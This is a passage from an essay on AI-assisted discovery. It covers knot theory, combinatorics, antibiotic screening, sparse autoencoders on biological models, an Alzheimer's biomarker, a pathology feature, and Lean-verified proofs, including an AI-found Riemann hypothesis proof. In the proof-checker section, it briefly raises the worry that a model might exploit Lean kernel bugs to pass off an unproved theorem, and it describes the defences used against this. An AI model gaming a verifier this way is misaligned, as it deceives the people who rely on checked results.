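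Davies and colleagues had already conceded part of this argument in their main paper, where they say that traditional methods could rediscover a simple relation such as Euler's formula for the faces, edges and corners of a polyhedron. They recommend networks for relations that are more complicated or involve many more quantities. They also say it is surprising that specialists had overlooked such a simple connection between the knot invariants. This seems to be their best reply, because simpler methods had been available for years and nobody had used them to find the relation. But the discovery may owe as much to the decision to compare these two families of invariants as to the network.

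Geordie Williamson, a coauthor who worked on the team's other case, is also cautious. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), he writes that there is "a lot of hype" and that deep learning remains hard to use in his research. He recommends it for problems that are difficult because they have many inputs, and by that standard the knot problem was a poor candidate. He also warns about functions whose output changes with every small change in the input, such as whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The rule is simple to state, but a standard network shown a tenth of the possible ten-digit strings does not reliably learn it. A simple relation may therefore exist even if a network fails to find one.

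Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". He points out that no teacher would guide students by reporting that a pattern holds in some percentage of cases, mostly because of three features. His objection is fair, because the network gave a hint about where to look but no explanation. The hint was useful only to people who knew what a longitude and a meridian were and could think of a meaningful way to combine them.

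### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

Davis gives deep learning more credit in the second case, which concerns permutations, the possible orderings of a set of objects. Certain pairs of permutations have a Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomial, an algebraic expression that mathematicians use to study symmetry. Each such pair also has a Bruhat interval, a graph that links the permutations between the two. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph's shape alone, without any labels, determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have 362,880 nodes, which makes patterns hard for people to see.

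A network predicted the polynomials' coefficients from unlabeled graphs with accuracies between 63% and 98%. When the team gave it a smaller part of each graph, as earlier research had suggested, accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%. Attribution then showed that the parts of the graph that most affected the predictions contained unusually many edges of one type, swaps involving the first or last object. The mathematicians had not expected this, and the network had never received the edges' labels.

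This clue led the team to split each graph into a hypercube (a cube with any number of dimensions) and a smaller interval. They proved a formula for the polynomial based on one particular split, and *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022) presents the formula in full. They also conjectured that every split of this kind gives the right answer, and checked this on about three million intervals. A proof would settle the original conjecture for permutations. Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the new conjecture for intervals that start from the permutation that leaves everything in place.

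In October 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript containing an internal model's proof of the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture itself. A stronger version, which breaks the intervals into smaller pieces, is still open, according to *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026). Caselli and Marietti (2026) write in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* that they had nearly finished an algorithm that computes the polynomials from the shape alone for some intervals, and that they still consider it worthwhile. Knowing that the shape determines the polynomial does not necessarily give a practical way to calculate it.

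### Later uses of small networks

Craven, Hughes and colleagues also used networks to look for relations between invariants. In *Learning knot invariants across dimensions* (2023), they predicted one invariant from another with over 99% accuracy. The knight move conjecture can explain this accuracy. Mathematicians have disproved that conjecture, but like the first conjecture about slope, it holds in nearly every example.

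*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious successor, automates most of the process. A language model chooses a prediction task, generates data, trains a small model and examines it for patterns. The language model then states a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and attempts a proof. The researchers applied the system to five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics and obtained new results on four. One result limited how combinatorial invariance could fail, but OpenAI's proof soon made it redundant.

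Examining the small models helped in some cases. In a controlled comparison, evidence from altering a network's internal activations led to rules that held up better on new examples. In another test, though, features extracted by a sparse autoencoder predicted the answer no better than random mixtures of the same activations. Zeng and colleagues also had to redirect the system at a decisive point. It kept looking for examples that would defeat a certain test at size five, then six, then seven, until they told it to look for a construction that would work at every size.

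## Biological models examined for new scientific findings

Once the topologists had proved their theorem about knots, they no longer needed the network. Biologists who find a pattern inside a network have to test it by experiment, because they can't prove it and have nothing like Stockfish to score it. To find out whether a molecule kills bacteria, for example, someone has to expose bacteria to it. Each new pattern needs its own experiment, which may take months.

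An examination of a biological model can have three outcomes. Researchers may recover a fact that biologists already know, which adds nothing to biology but suggests that the method works. They may arrive at a new hypothesis. Or someone may confirm that hypothesis without relying on the model, in a laboratory or on new patients. The model has led to a new fact only in this third case.

### A new class of antibiotics

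Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, reached the third outcome. They were looking for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium with dangerous drug-resistant strains known as MRSA. They tested 39,312 compounds for their ability to stop the bacterium's growth and for harm to three types of human cell. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both results for untested compounds.

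| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Tested to produce the training data | 39,312 |
| Active against *S. aureus* among these | 512 |
| Scored by the trained networks | 12,076,365 |
| Predicted to be active and harmless to human cells | 3,646 |
| Tested in the laboratory after further filtering | 283 |
| Singled out from the new class for closer study | 2 |

The further filtering removed compounds that closely resembled known antibiotics, so that the team would not spend its time rediscovering penicillin.

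To find what the promising molecules had in common, Wong and colleagues looked for the part of each molecule that accounted for its high score. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses to explore moves, except that each move removes a piece from the edge of the molecule. Suppose the network gives a molecule a score of 0.8. If the score is still 0.75 after the search removes one ring, that ring contributes little to the score. If removing another ring cuts the score to 0.1, the search puts it back. The small part that remains and still scores well is the molecule's "rationale", and molecules with the same rationale form a possible structural class.

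A chemist can tell from a molecule's formula whether it contains a rationale before testing anything, so a rationale has the main property that the Supreme Court wanted from a "general quality" in *Amgen*. But a rationale can be wrong, because a network may score a fragment highly due to some peculiarity of the training compounds.

Among the 283 compounds tested in the laboratory, active ones were more common in the classes defined by rationales. That comparison tests the explanation, whereas a single active molecule would only have verified one of the network's predictions. Chemists could have grouped the active molecules by structure after the tests, but the rationales defined the groups beforehand.

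One class of compounds worked against MRSA and against enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin. Bacteria did not readily become resistant to it, and in mice it reduced MRSA infections about tenfold. Any laboratory can make these compounds and repeat the tests without the networks.

The networks did not reveal how the compounds kill bacteria, because their training data recorded only whether growth stopped. The team found the likely mechanism through further experiments. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds dissipate the proton motive force, the difference in charge and acidity across its membrane that a bacterium uses to produce energy. The compounds seem to do little damage to human cell membranes. A chemist who wants to design a better drug would want to know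 both the rationale and the mechanism, although a patent on the compounds would require neither.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Wong and colleagues used their networks to investigate one property, while other researchers want to know what a general model has learned and whether any of it is new. Many study protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences much as a text model fills in missing words. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe the hope as "studying the model to study the biology" in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*.

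The individual units of such a model are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition, and they try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, which others have used on chess programs. The autoencoder first turns the model's activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

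x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a table of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and each d is a feature's direction. Training adjusts all of these except ReLU to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is α times the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. The directions must have a fixed length, such as 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

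Suppose a model has two units, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b is 0 and α is 0.1. The activations (3, 4) are exactly 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. They are also exactly 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of only 0.5. Training therefore favors the solution with one active feature. (Lowering that feature's strength to 4.95 reduces the total loss slightly further, to 0.4975, so the penalty also makes features look a little weaker than they are.) Someone who looked only at the first unit would see it respond to both the first and third features, although these may stand for unrelated things.

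This calculation includes no reward for features that make sense to people. Gujral, who trained sparse autoencoders on protein models, says in MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that making the features very sparse turns out to make them interpretable. Researchers have to measure how often this happens.

### Features that match known proteins

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) examined the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model with six layers of 320 units. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder with 10,240 features, using five million proteins. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked binding sites, structural regions and other parts of proteins.

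A feature counted as a match if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. F1 combines precision P (the share of the feature's activity that falls inside regions with the label) and recall R (the share of those regions that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Simon and Zou calculated precision per amino acid but recall per region. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never responds anywhere else, so its precision is 1. Its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 if recall were calculated per amino acid, but both are 1 when recall is calculated per region. Calculating recall per region is reasonable, since the feature identifies every such region in the test, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature responds throughout the region.

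The best layer had 2,548 matching features, about a quarter of its total, and features matched up to 143 concepts. Individual units had at most 46 matches in a layer and matched at most 15 concepts. Simon and Zou repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Its features often picked out particular amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. This is good evidence against the objection that autoencoders would find such patterns in any network, although it doesn't rule out biases in the proteins themselves.

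Features of a larger model match more concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares features from two sizes of ESM-2 against 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Features from the small version matched 72 or 95 concepts, depending on the type of autoencoder, and those from the three-billion-parameter version matched 233.

These matches recover known facts, so they are a useful check, but the database's curators can't learn anything new from them. The interesting features are therefore the unmatched ones, which made up more than 80% of those that Simon and Zou found across all layers.

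### What the unmatched features contain

A feature may match no Swiss-Prot label because it represents something biologists do not know, because the database has no label for something they do know, or because the feature has no biological meaning. Simon and Zou give clear examples only of gaps in the database. One feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It responded strongly to one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, another database, already listed a Nudix pattern for that protein, so the response revealed a missing Swiss-Prot label rather than a new fact.

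Another feature activates near the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot marks these sites in one protein, and Simon and Zou used the feature to hypothesize where they lie in related proteins where they are not marked. They write that these suggestions need further validation. No unmatched feature from their study seems to have led to a finding confirmed in the laboratory.

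Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to describe features that had no label. They gave it proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, and it described what the proteins had in common. Critics object to such labels because whoever writes them has already seen the examples, and a fluent writer can find something in common among almost any twenty proteins.

Simon and Zou tested the descriptions by giving Claude a fresh set of proteins, with database information about each, and asking it to predict from the description how strongly the feature would respond. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual strengths was 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. This is a transfer test with a language model as the learner. The descriptions evidently contain information that generalizes to new proteins, but nobody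 checked whether a biologist could use them equally well. A description can also help predict when a feature responds even if it is wrong about the biology.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) studies a newer protein model, using an autoencoder that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of 64 active features for each amino acid. GPT-5 wrote a description of each of the 16,384 features. Among other categories, the descriptions assign 1,189 features to catalysis, 2,984 to binding sites, and 3,096 to structural patterns. Only 271 features fall outside the 11 categories that the study names. The increase from the less than 20% of features that Swiss-Prot could label mostly reflects the change of labeler, because a database may have no match for a feature, while a language model asked for a description will usually produce one.

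Researchers could also choose the labels first. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses known annotations during training to tie features to particular concepts. This addresses the objection to choosing labels afterward, but it biases the features toward what biologists already know, which works against finding anything new.

### A virus detector in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model of DNA trained on 9 trillion base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that the model's representations correspond to the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of genes, the binding sites of proteins that control genes, and prophages (viral genomes lodged in bacterial DNA). The analysis used an autoencoder that Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, trained on the model's layer 26.

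The developers started from known concepts and searched for features that were unusually active where each concept was present. This method can show whether a known concept has a feature, but not how many features match no known concept. Some of the matches also hold for DNA outside the training data. For example, features that marked boundaries within human genes also marked such boundaries in the woolly mammoth genome.

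The prophage feature has had the most scrutiny. Besides known prophages, it responds to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. It also responded when the developers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, which come from no virus, so it must depend at least partly on the repeated DNA around the spacers. Its response to spacers therefore does not show that the model has learned where they come from, and "viral DNA" is not quite the right name for the feature. The feature also responded to some regions that standard software had not marked as viral but that contain genes typical of prophages. These regions are unconfirmed candidates for new prophages.

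*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tests the feature on other genomes. The feature responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but in others its signal was noisy or appeared in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations for this task. That is impressive for a feature that nobody trained to find viruses, but the results also show the risk of judging a feature by a few well-chosen genomes.

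### Correlation and cause in cell models

Matches to known biology can hide how little a model has learned about gene regulation. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Sparse autoencoders applied to these models yielded more than 107,000 features, many of which matched known groups of genes that work together.

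Kendiukhov then compared the features with experiments. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. Biologists can suppress one such gene with a technique called CRISPRi and see which others change. If a model had learned what a factor controls, suppressing the factor should affect the features for its targets in particular. This happened for 3 of 48 factors. The number rose to 5 with data from several tissues. A test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three successes among 48 factors by chance.

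A second study by the same researcher, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), switched off features one at a time and recorded how later features changed. The links between features correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall in the CRISPRi experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active together, but little about which genes control which. Someone who inspected only the features that match textbooks would probably have expected much better results. An overseer who relied on those features to choose a drug target could easily pick a gene whose activity rises and falls with the disease without causing it.

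### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes work with the company Prima Mente on Pleiades, a model with seven billion weights. Researchers used an autoencoder to find out what the model relied on, then tried to do without the model. Pleiades was trained on DNA from inside cells and on the short fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. The training data included methyl groups, chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active.

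Prima Mente had trained a classifier on Pleiades's representations to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. The samples came from 81 people at Oxford, about half of them patients. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate. Goodfire expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation, since earlier research had linked methylation to Alzheimer's.

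Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients, as the knot theorists had, to find which features affected the diagnosis most. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The model also represented some lengths in unusual detail, including lengths near 167 base pairs. Biologists know this length well because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools to form units called nucleosomes, and the DNA around one spool, plus a short linker, is about 167 base pairs long.

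The model's sensitivity to a fragment length of 167 base pairs reflects a fact that was already known. The new hypothesis was that DNA fragment lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to detect tumors, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried using them to detect Alzheimer's.

### From nine features to a simple rule

Goodfire did not translate the nine features directly. Its researchers chose seven ordinary measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome. They calculated each measure for 354 regions of the genome, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements. They then drew 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the 11 measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of them. These went into a logistic regression, a weighted sum that yields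 the odds of disease:

log(odds of Alzheimer's) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

Anyone with sequenced blood samples can apply this rule without Pleiades. But with 2,478 candidate measurements and 81 people, some measurements will look useful by chance. Resampling the same 81 people cannot correct for this, so the rule needed testing on other patients.

Goodfire tested the rule on 25 people from a separate group, which differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and sample collection. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the rule scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so random guessing gives 0.5.

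| Inputs to the rule | AUROC in the second group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of the fragments | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people were patients, they would form 156 pairs with the other 13, and the fragment rule would put about 122 of those pairs in the right order. The result is better than guessing. It is much less certain that fragment length beats methylation, because the intervals overlap widely. Goodfire's claim that its rule generalizes better than earlier kinds of marker is therefore premature, although Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small.

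Goodfire also raises the possibility that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Blood cells that die in the tube release DNA too, so the lengths could differ simply because patients' blood sat longer at one clinic than healthy volunteers' blood did at another. A model trained on those samples would learn the difference, and an autoencoder would detect it.

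Two results suggest that the rule detects more than how clinics handle the blood of sick people. It worked to some degree on samples from a different group, and it failed on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), where a rule that only detected blood handling might well have worked too. Neither result is decisive, because both Alzheimer's groups could share a quirk that the Parkinson's data lack. The hypothesis has passed a first test without the model, but it needs a larger test (Goodfire says validation is under way) and a biological mechanism before it counts as a new fact.

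Goodfire calls this use of interpretability "hypothesis triage", meaning that the model helps researchers decide what to test first. The term also fits the knot network's role, but the topologists could check their hint on millions of knots, while Goodfire had 25 people on whom to check its hypothesis.

### Teaching pathologists a feature found by a network

None of these studies taught biologists a concept and then tested them on it. The closest example involves pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope. Google researchers and colleagues trained a network to use images of colorectal tumors to predict how long patients would survive. According to *Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023), the usual methods of explaining the network's predictions gave no clear insight. The team therefore used a second network to group small patches of the images by appearance,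 and calculated the average predicted risk of each group.

One group of patches had a high risk and a distinctive appearance. Pathologists saw abnormal tumor cells close to fat in them, and the team named this pattern the tumor adipose feature. Naming it after the fact was harmless here because the next step was to test whether people could use the feature.

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues had two pathologists study example patches of the feature and practice on some old cases. The pathologists then scored glass slides from 258 other patients in Italy without using the network or knowing the patients' outcomes. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether the feature was widespread. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, well above the 0.23 to 0.28 reported for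 one standard sign of colorectal cancer on ordinary slides.

Within eight years, 40 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died, compared with 81 of the other 195, some of whom the researchers had followed for less time. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% interval 1.23 to 2.85). The link held after also adjusting for age, tumor grade and other standard information. The pathologists had therefore learned a concept from a network, applied it to new patients, and confirmed that it predicted those patients' survival.

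However, the study had no comparison group. Nobody asked the two pathologists, or untaught colleagues, to predict survival from the same slides, so it doesn't measure whether the lesson improved anyone's predictions. The two pathologists, who had 8 and 12 years of experience in the field, also co-authored the study, and less motivated pathologists might learn less.

The concept was also probably not unique to the network. At about the same time, pathologists in Germany noticed by eye that tumors in direct contact with fat cells are more dangerous. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the two patterns. All 25 patches most typical of the network's feature met the human definition, as did 117 of all 175 patches with the feature. None of the 125 patches without it did.

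The human definition may even be better than the network's. Among 138 cancers with no direct contact, about a third still had the network's feature, and those patients did not do significantly worse than the rest. With only about 45 such patients, the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that contact matters more than closeness. The network's feature marked roughly the right part of the slide, but people using microscopes had described what was there more precisely.

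This independent agreement is stronger evidence against an artifact than further analysis of the network would have been. It has held up in 2026. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients in four groups, finds direct contact with fat more often in tumors that a network rates as high-risk. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* pools studies of the human-defined pattern and treats the overlap as evidence that the pattern is biologically meaningful, though all of those studies were retrospective.

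Why fat should matter is still uncertain. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, which first described the network's feature, suggests that fat cells may help the tumor, that obesity or bowel inflammation may play a part, or that the feature may simply mark tumors with ragged, invasive edges. Reitsam and colleagues link poor survival to high activity of two genes involved in handling fat, which favors the first explanation but doesn't establish it. A pathologist can now recognize the pattern and estimate the risk, but doesn't know whether a drug that blocked the tumor's use of fat would help the patient.

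## Machine proofs that are verified but hard to understand

A program can confirm a mathematical proof in hours, without anyone reading it, if the proof is written in a suitable computer language. Biologists, by comparison, may wait years to learn whether a pattern they found in a network holds in patients. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checkable proofs for famous open problems, and some were confirmed well before anyone explained them. The knot theorem was different because people wrote the proof themselves, with only a hint from the network.

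### What a proof checker checks

A formal proof spells out every definition and inference, including the steps that ordinary proofs leave to the reader. It is written in a language with fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step obeys them. The most popular such language is Lean, whose users maintain a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

Lean treats a proof as an expression and works out which statement the expression proves. Let P and Q be any two statements. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one can write

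fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

This takes a proof h of "P and Q" and swaps its two halves. The checker works out that h.2 proves Q and h.1 proves P, so the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ proves "Q and P", as required. It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, which proves "P and Q" instead.

A small part of Lean called the kernel decides whether to accept a proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that any statement the kernel accepts follows from the axioms, no matter how anyone found the proof. A language model can therefore write the whole proof, and the kernel should reject it if it contains a mistake.

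The kernel is a program and can have bugs. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one to avoid proving a hard theorem. Breitner has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof (relative to standard set theory) that it never accepts a false theorem.

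### Checking what the theorem says

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a Lean version that covers all natural numbers a, b and c. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

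That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. Suppose the author remembers that the numbers must be positive but types a < 0 instead of 0 < a. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem covers no cases, and the kernel will accept a very short proof.

A mathematician who reads Lean would probably notice if a theorem had been mistranslated. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe a game they used to teach colleagues to spot such errors. A language model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

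The task becomes much harder when a statement depends on many definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in algebra. Buzzard says that stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

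### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website that Claude wrote at Dunn's request, shows that this sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime number. The function therefore carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part ½.

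The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Up to one million there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis holds, the error at that point cannot exceed about 550.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a Lean archive and a four-page note, which Maier says describes the mathematics only in fragments. The archive has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. It also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which track primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a given number, such as remainder 1 when divided by 4.

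The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The formal statement posed few problems because it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a version of the statement as part of a larger project, and experts had vetted that version before anyone had a proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly this statement, and dozens of people compiled the archive.

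One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the whole Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The main results depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which are definitions, lemmas and theorems (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), so nanoda checked roughly 900 a second. The checks found no missing proofs and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, so the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the remaining questions are about why it is true.

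### What mathematicians can follow

Two days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge, who had said that he had not mastered large parts of it. The proof's outline is clearer. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps that follow from it.

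In rough outline, the familiar steps begin with G(x), the sum of a certain quantity over the primes and their powers up to x, minus the sum's expected size. A zero of the zeta function with real part β makes G swing up and down by an amount that grows like x to the power β. At x = 10¹⁰, a zero with real part 0.6 would produce swings of about a million, ten times as large as those from a zero with real part ½. So if G stays below roughly the square root of x over stretches long enough to contain a full swing, no zero can have a real part greater than ½. None can have a real part less than ½ either, because the zeros come in mirrored pairs, and one at 0.4 would need a partner at 0.6. The actual proof uses combinations of such sums, chosen so that the effect of a zero cannot cancel out.

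The hard estimate is the upper limit on G. Alpöge's method derives from one Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for certain curves. Stepanov used polynomials with zeros repeated many times at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating these repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For primes up to x, the chain has about √x links.

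The first attempts to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical prose all leave this estimate unproved. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an average over primes, but does not derive the arithmetic bound that the argument needs.

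So no complete readable account had appeared by early December, though many mathematicians were interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss it.

Two weeks is also a very short time. The partial accounts already help readers decide which part of the archive to study. A number theorist who wants the new idea can skip the analysis and go straight to the theta lifts.

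### Making the proof shorter

Early reports probably made the proof sound harder to read than it is. Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later said this number was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages. He had not tried to keep the proof short, since he didn't expect to produce anything readable, and he wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

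Volunteers first tried to shrink the archive automatically by deleting everything that the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this would have removed at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers did learn that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the archive. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

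On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite that he had made with colleagues and Claude.

| Version | Approximate lines of code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original archive | 17 million | Accepted by several checkers |
| Automatic trimming | 16 million at best | Never compiled |
| Rewrite, readable edition | 300,000 | Includes guides and documentation for people |
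| Rewrite, compact edition | 76,000 | Accepted by six kernels |

The compact version proves the same five theorems as the original, and Rubinstein's team confirmed this within a day. It can be built in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer, while the original needed 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate applies the original's ratio of pages to lines, assuming the original is 250,000 pages long, a figure Alpöge called a joke. If the original is 60,000 pages, the same method gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because heavily compressed code has more mathematics per line. Still, a determined group of specialists could study a proof of several hundred or even a thousand pages, but not one of 60,000.

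Prose written from a Lean proof may present a different argument from the one Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September result that the equations of fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it. The theorem had a valid formal proof, but readers of the written proof were studying a different argument that nobody had checked by machine. The same could happen to a prose account of Alpöge's archive. Sernau's rewrite avoids the problem because the kernels checked it again. Rubinstein's guide lists its unproved hypotheses and identifies what it takes from the Lean code, so readers can at least tell which parts they are taking on trust.

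### Results that people absorbed

People have found some other machine proofs easier to understand. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could reduce the exponent. They assumed much the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, which took about n³ steps. An internal Anthropic model refuted both assumptions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

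For a billion numbers, the first change saves less than 2% of the steps even if the new method has no extra overhead, so nobody will use it to save time. It matters because many other results relied on the old assumptions. Vassilevska Williams writes in a note on the paper that the two authors simplified the model's proof and made it stronger. Extending a result is a good sign that someone has understood it, and a better one than reciting the steps, though it would be a weaker sign if a model had done the extending.

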